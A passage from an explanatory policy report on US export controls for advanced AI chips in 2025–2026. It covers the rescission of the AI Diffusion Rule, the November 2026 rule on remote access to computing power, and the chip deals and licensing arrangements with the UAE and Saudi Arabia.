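Without a replacement, exporters had to work out which older controls still applied. The most important, in force since 17 November 2023, required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country, including the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

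The AI Diffusion Rule had amended some of the same passages of the EAR as the 2023 requirement, and after May 2025 some companies were unsure whether BIS was still enforcing that requirement. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it was (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). BIS (2026) reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy had never covered it.

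Bloomberg reported that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times suggested that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month lapse, but the guidance came less than 13 months after the May 2025 announcement. BIS had the stronger legal argument, because the 2023 requirement also appeared in a separate EAR section on end users. That does not show whether exporters understood this at the time, or how many chips they sold to such subsidiaries in the meantime.

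### The gap in the foundry rule

The non-enforcement policy also weakened a rule on chip manufacturing. BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, the day after the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, struggled to tell whether a small, unfamiliar customer was ordering AI chips for Huawei or another restricted company.

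The rule therefore required foundries and chip packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show that BIS had approved or authorised its designer, or that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

But the presumption only determines how a foundry must classify a chip. The chip's destination and buyer determine whether the foundry needs a licence. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, every destination required a licence or an exception, so the classification always mattered. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a Taiwanese foundry could presume a chip was controlled and still ship it without a licence to a designer in Singapore. If the foundry knew the designer had a Chinese parent, it still needed a licence under the 2023 requirement. The gap therefore mainly benefited front companies that hid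 their Chinese owners, which were the customers the foundry rule was meant to catch.

In July 2026 Senator Warren alleged in a letter that the non-enforcement policy had opened this gap. The mechanism she described follows from the text of the two rules, but that does not show how many chips, if any, reached China this way.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed part of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In the rule, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as a recent executive order requires. BIS (2026) said in the press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting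 GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration acted amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress.

The main new control concerns renting computing power. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, so Chinese companies could legally rent it abroad. One example in McQue's (2026) NPR report, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, is Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

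BIS now requires a licence to ship or transfer the chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. An operator that takes on such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence. These requirements do not redefine renting as an export. BIS will consider applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

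"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. This is less than half of what a single small buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule, and far too little to train a leading model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the rule's control on model weights. The low limit makes it harder for a Chinese developer to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so the developer could not avoid the limit by spreading the work among linked sites.

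BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it did not consider them the same security threat. The exemption is large, since several of China's biggest technology companies run such systems. It will also be hard to police, because the same chips can run a video recommender or train a language model, and BIS relies on operators to know how their customers are using them.

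Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is vague, perhaps because BIS had long told the industry that its rules did not cover this business. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legal status of past rentals "significant but contestable".

### Which countries now need licences

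The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the older list of controlled destinations with a worldwide requirement. Deleting that requirement alone would not have brought the list back, so the November rule restores it for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups include China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, although a separate rule of July 2026 gave the Emirates special treatment. In January 2026, BIS had also begun to review some chip sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200.

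The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and a less favorable status under the EAR on countries that tolerate evasion.

Companies that are headquartered or have their ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The first monthly reporting cycle began on 1 December, according to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, as universal VEU status would have done, but without its limits on how much of their computing power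 they can place abroad.

A buyer's treatment now depends much more on its country. An Indian or Polish company can order 100,000 H100s without a licence if it has no Chinese parent and does not rent significant computing power to Chinese customers. Under the AI Diffusion Rule it would have needed national VEU status. A Malaysian university that wants 1,000 H100s now needs a licence, whereas the old exception for small orders would have covered it. The new approach removes the grievance of Poland and the Baltic states and concentrates on places with more evidence of diversion. It does not limit how much computing power any country can accumulate, though such limits were the Biden rule's other purpose.

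Because the rule restores some destinations and adds others, foundries again need a licence to send chips classified as controlled to the places that worry BIS most. The rule also removes some of the ways foundries and packagers could overcome the presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country subject to the licence requirement. A front company in a country outside the list could still exploit the remaining gap unless the foundry discovered who owned it.

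### What survived of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps two parts of it. Gayed listed the deletions, and Morrison Foerster confirmed the main ones.

| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for chips | Replaced by requirements for D:1, D:4, D:5 and five more countries |
| Country allocations | Removed |
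| Exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and small orders | Removed |
| Universal and national VEU limits | Removed |
| Control on closed model weights | Removed, with no replacement |
| Exception for chip development and manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made advanced chips | Kept |

The new control on data centres would be weak without the reach over foreign-made chips, because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan.

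It is unclear from Gayed's account whether operators can still use the simpler October 2024 version of the validated end user scheme for data centres. Gayed writes in one place that the rescission removed the whole scheme, and in another that it removed only the caps.

It is clearer that BIS removed the control on model weights. It deleted their entry from its list of controlled items, along with the definition, the licence requirement, the provision covering models trained abroad and the warning to cloud companies about training models for foreign customers. The November rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented American chips, but it would not control the transfer of a finished model.

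Companies may still face questions about the period before the repeal. BIS said in the new rule that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which should help exporters who relied on the 2025 announcement. But repealing a rule does not ordinarily make earlier violations lawful, so the government could probably still, in principle, bring cases within the five-year limit.

### The chip bills before Congress

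John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes China had exploited for years. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. In early December 2026 Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, and The Washington Sun (2026) reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval. Controls in a statute would be harder to abandon than the AI Diffusion Rule was, because BIS could not repeal them by issuing a rule.

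## The chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

For the largest foreign data centres, the Trump administration replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's general formula with government-by-government negotiations, beginning with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025.

### Why the Gulf was contested

AI data centres need a lot of electricity and capital, and both countries have cheap energy and state funds willing to spend heavily on AI. The main AI company in the Emirates is G42. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign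 wealth fund.

American officials worried about both countries' links to China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. According to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story on KSL, the Emirates' Chinese ties limited their access to American chips under Biden. Fortune (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and that its state oil company, Aramco, has spoken openly about using DeepSeek's models.

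Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, in April 2024, was an early attempt to deal with this. The two companies signed a security agreement backed by both governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. A month later they announced a $1 billion project in Kenya that included a data centre and cloud services. The Washington Institute's November 2024 policy paper *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* used the Kenya project to illustrate the American dilemma. Sharing technology with Gulf companies could extend American influence into third countries, but too much caution could push the Gulf towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration later offered the Emirates much the same bargain that Microsoft had offered G42, on a far larger scale.

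### The agreements of May 2025

On 13 May, during Trump's visit to Riyadh, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The Saudi company Humain agreed to buy chips from NVIDIA, starting with 18,000 GB300s. It planned to build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, containing several hundred thousand chips.

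Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest group of AI data centres outside the United States. G42 would build it and American companies would help run it. Its computing power was meant for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

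The White House (2025) said that, in return, the Emirates agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as their own. They also promised to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. The Straits Times reported that they agreed to cut their AI ties with China as well.

Reuters' sources said the Emirates might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but the official statements did not mention this.

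### The approvals of November 2025

G42 and Humain needed export licences to receive the chips, and six months passed before Commerce approved any. According to press reports at the time, the delay arose because some officials feared that chips would reach China through the Emirates and because Commerce first wanted firm plans for the promised Emirati investments.

On 19 November, Commerce authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The approval came hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as the approval allowed. Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

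Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Commerce did not say what these were.

### How the approvals compare with the old caps

Nvidia rates a GB300 system of 72 chips at about 1,100 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or about 15,300 trillion per chip. Multiplying by the bit length of 4 gives each chip a TPP of about 61,000, so 35,000 chips have a TPP of about 2.14 billion, equivalent to about 135,000 H100s.

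| Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | 35,000 GB300s as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 270% |
| Country allocation with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 135% |
| National VEU, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 135% |
| National VEU, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 50% |
| National VEU, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 42% |

This calculation rests on two assumptions. First, it uses 4-bit operations because they give the GB300 its highest TPP. Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit operations, on which the GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s would match about 88,000 H100s. Second, it counts each processor as one chip. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module containing two of these processors, and the total would double if Commerce was counting modules.

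Under the AI Diffusion Rule, G42 could not have bought the number of chips that Commerce approved in November through ordinary licences. As a national validated end user (VEU), it could have bought that many from the second quarter of 2026, when its ceiling would have risen to about 170,000 H100s. By the end of 2026, it could have owned twice as many chips as Commerce approved. The November approvals therefore came only slightly earlier than the rule would have allowed for a national VEU.

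The long-term plans are a much bigger departure. If the Emirates imported 500,000 GB300s a year, it would import six times the 2027 ceiling for a national VEU every year. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate the full campus would hold 2.5 million, about 30 times the ceiling if they were all GB300s. Under the Biden rule, American cloud companies with universal VEU status could have supplied some of this, but each only up to 7 per cent of its own computing power.

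### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates into Group A:5, the most favoured country group in the EAR. It also removed the country from Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

BIS was not enforcing the chip licence requirement for countries in Group A:5, so the move alone would have let almost any Emirati buyer import unlimited chips. To prevent this, BIS said in the Federal Register (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*) that it would keep requiring licences for the Emirates, except for a list of approved recipients.

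For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule instead of writing a new one. BIS was therefore using part of that rule to control sales to Emirati companies 14 months after the non-enforcement order. This is hard to reconcile with its November 2026 statement that it had never enforced the rule.

Some approved recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for other sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites.

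| Recipient in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX | Licence needed, with favourable review | No |
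| Everyone else | Licence needed | No |

Approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list. Microsoft is listed, so it can bring 100,000 GB300s into its own Emirati data centre without a licence. A Dubai bank that is not listed needs a licence even for a single server of advanced chips, though it could apply to join. The Commerce Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the National Security Adviser.

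*US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objected to press reports that the rule had made chips licence-free for the Emirates in general. The exemption covers only approved companies. But those companies would have placed most of the very large orders, and BIS set no limit on how many chips they could receive. They still need licences for prohibited uses and users, such as Chinese-owned companies.

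If G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to stay on the list. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, creating an American parent or selling a majority stake, which would have very different effects on who controls the chips. The regulatory text is stricter than BIS's explanation, because it ends both approvals on that date unless BIS announces otherwise.

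The promise to MGX is weaker. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the company. It did not put this in the regulation itself, so MGX still needs a licence for each transaction.

BIS linked the new status to the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the Emirates' support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war. The rule also lifted restrictions on supporting the Emirates' drone programmes. Chip access had become part of a military alliance, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had not offered countries better terms for helping in a war.

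Four days later, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule but was working on other new rules, according to Morgan Lewis.

### Saudi Arabia's weaker position

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule. It remains in Group D:4, so Humain must get a licence for any chips beyond its approved 35,000, and American companies need licences for their own data centres there. The November 2026 rule's exemption for American companies does not apply in Saudi Arabia, because it covers only the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement.

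Humain's plan to buy 600,000 chips would require many more approvals from Commerce, or one much larger one, and Commerce could demand something new each time. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf countries. Saudi Arabia might then get a similar list of approved companies, but it had not received one by early December 2026.

Humain has also bought from Nvidia's competitors. Fortune reported that it agreed to a $10 billion deal for 500 megawatts of AMD chips and a separate deal for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm chips. These purchases make Humain less dependent on a single supplier, but it still depends on the US government because the EAR cover advanced chips from all American companies.

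### What the companies have built

By autumn 2026 the companies had built far less than they had announced. G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). At Soliman's ratio, this phase alone would need about 100,000 chips, far more than the 35,000 G42 had been approved for, but the July rule removed that obstacle.

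In March, Iranian attacks during the war damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed its supposed location. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the 5-gigawatt plan, The Straits Times reported. The first gigawatt would probably go ahead near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, with added protection. The rest would probably be spread around the country, and some of it might go underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

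In Saudi Arabia, data centres with AMD's chips were serving customers by September, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. In October, Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

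That month Humain also announced a plan with Nvidia for 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. It would install about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the same generation as the GB300, from the last quarter of 2026, and about 21,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin, in mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 70 megawatts for Vera Rubin would go to an unnamed American customer. The Vera Rubin phase still depended on final agreements. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain did not say whether the plan was new or part of its earlier promises. Even if it was entirely new, it would cover less than 5 per cent of the 600,000 chips announced a year before.

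It is unclear how many of the chips approved in November 2025 have reached either company.

### Does the United States gain from the deals?

Soliman argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States should add Gulf energy and money to its own. American cloud companies would get a base for serving Asia and Africa, and Gulf governments would build on American rather than Chinese technology. The Emirati campus fits this argument better than most foreign projects because American companies will operate its first gigawatt and the July rule favours American companies over local ones.

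It is harder to say whether the deals move computing power abroad that would otherwise have stayed in the United States, which was one of the Biden administration's main fears. The Emirates' promise to match their own data centres with American ones is meant to prevent this. But if an Emirati fund pays for a data centre in Texas that Oracle would have built anyway, the United States gains no computing power to offset what the Emirates gain. Commerce said in July that the Emirates had reaffirmed the promise, but the American data centres could still be ones that would have been built without it.

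The Iranian attacks strengthened the case against building data centres in the Gulf. Export controls can reduce the risk that chips will be stolen or misused, but not the risk of a missile strike. If American companies rely on Gulf data centres, they will also depend on the region's air defences.

Critics also worry about diversion. When Senator Warren attacked the July rule, she cited reported concerns that sensitive technology would pass to China. Physical smuggling is probably less likely from a few very large, closely watched sites than from many small buyers. Renting computing power to Chinese companies is a more plausible risk, and the rule of November 2026 now limits it worldwide. Commerce has an export control officer in the Emirates and says it works closely with the authorities there. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the country's new export status would strengthen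 AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Outsiders cannot easily check these assurances, because Commerce did not publish the security conditions it set in November 2025. Even Soliman, who supports the deals, asked Commerce to publish them, partly so that other companies would know what to expect. The security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, were public.

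*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls in July. The Emirates had already promised matching investment and protection against diversion in 2025. Their help in the war was new, but it came before the July rule, so the rule looks more like a reward than a trade. The April 2027 deadline does leave Washington some leverage over G42.

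The most serious ethical objection concerns President Trump's family business. MGX used USD1, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1, so the investment brought it a lot of business. Warren also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million from the purchase. She called the July rule "corrupt" and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler to testify.

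*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (CNBC, 2026) said the rule contained no evidence that these dealings had influenced Commerce, but a regulation would be unlikely to record such influence. Commerce gave reasons for favouring the Emirates as a country, including their military support and export controls. These do not explain why BIS singled out MGX, which could already apply for licences like any other company. The conflict of interest is real whether or not it changed the decision. A general formula would have reduced the scope for it, because BIS would have had no reason to promise one investor a favourable review.

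Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 will probably slow new deals more than existing ones. Soliman told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments, but that Huang had been their main driver. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, check more carefully how customers use its chips and announce fewer large deals. According to Hancock, Gulf governments were more immediately concerned that the upheaval at Nvidia would make Washington reluctant to approve further exports. Such reluctance would affect Humain most, because it still needs a licence for every new purchase.
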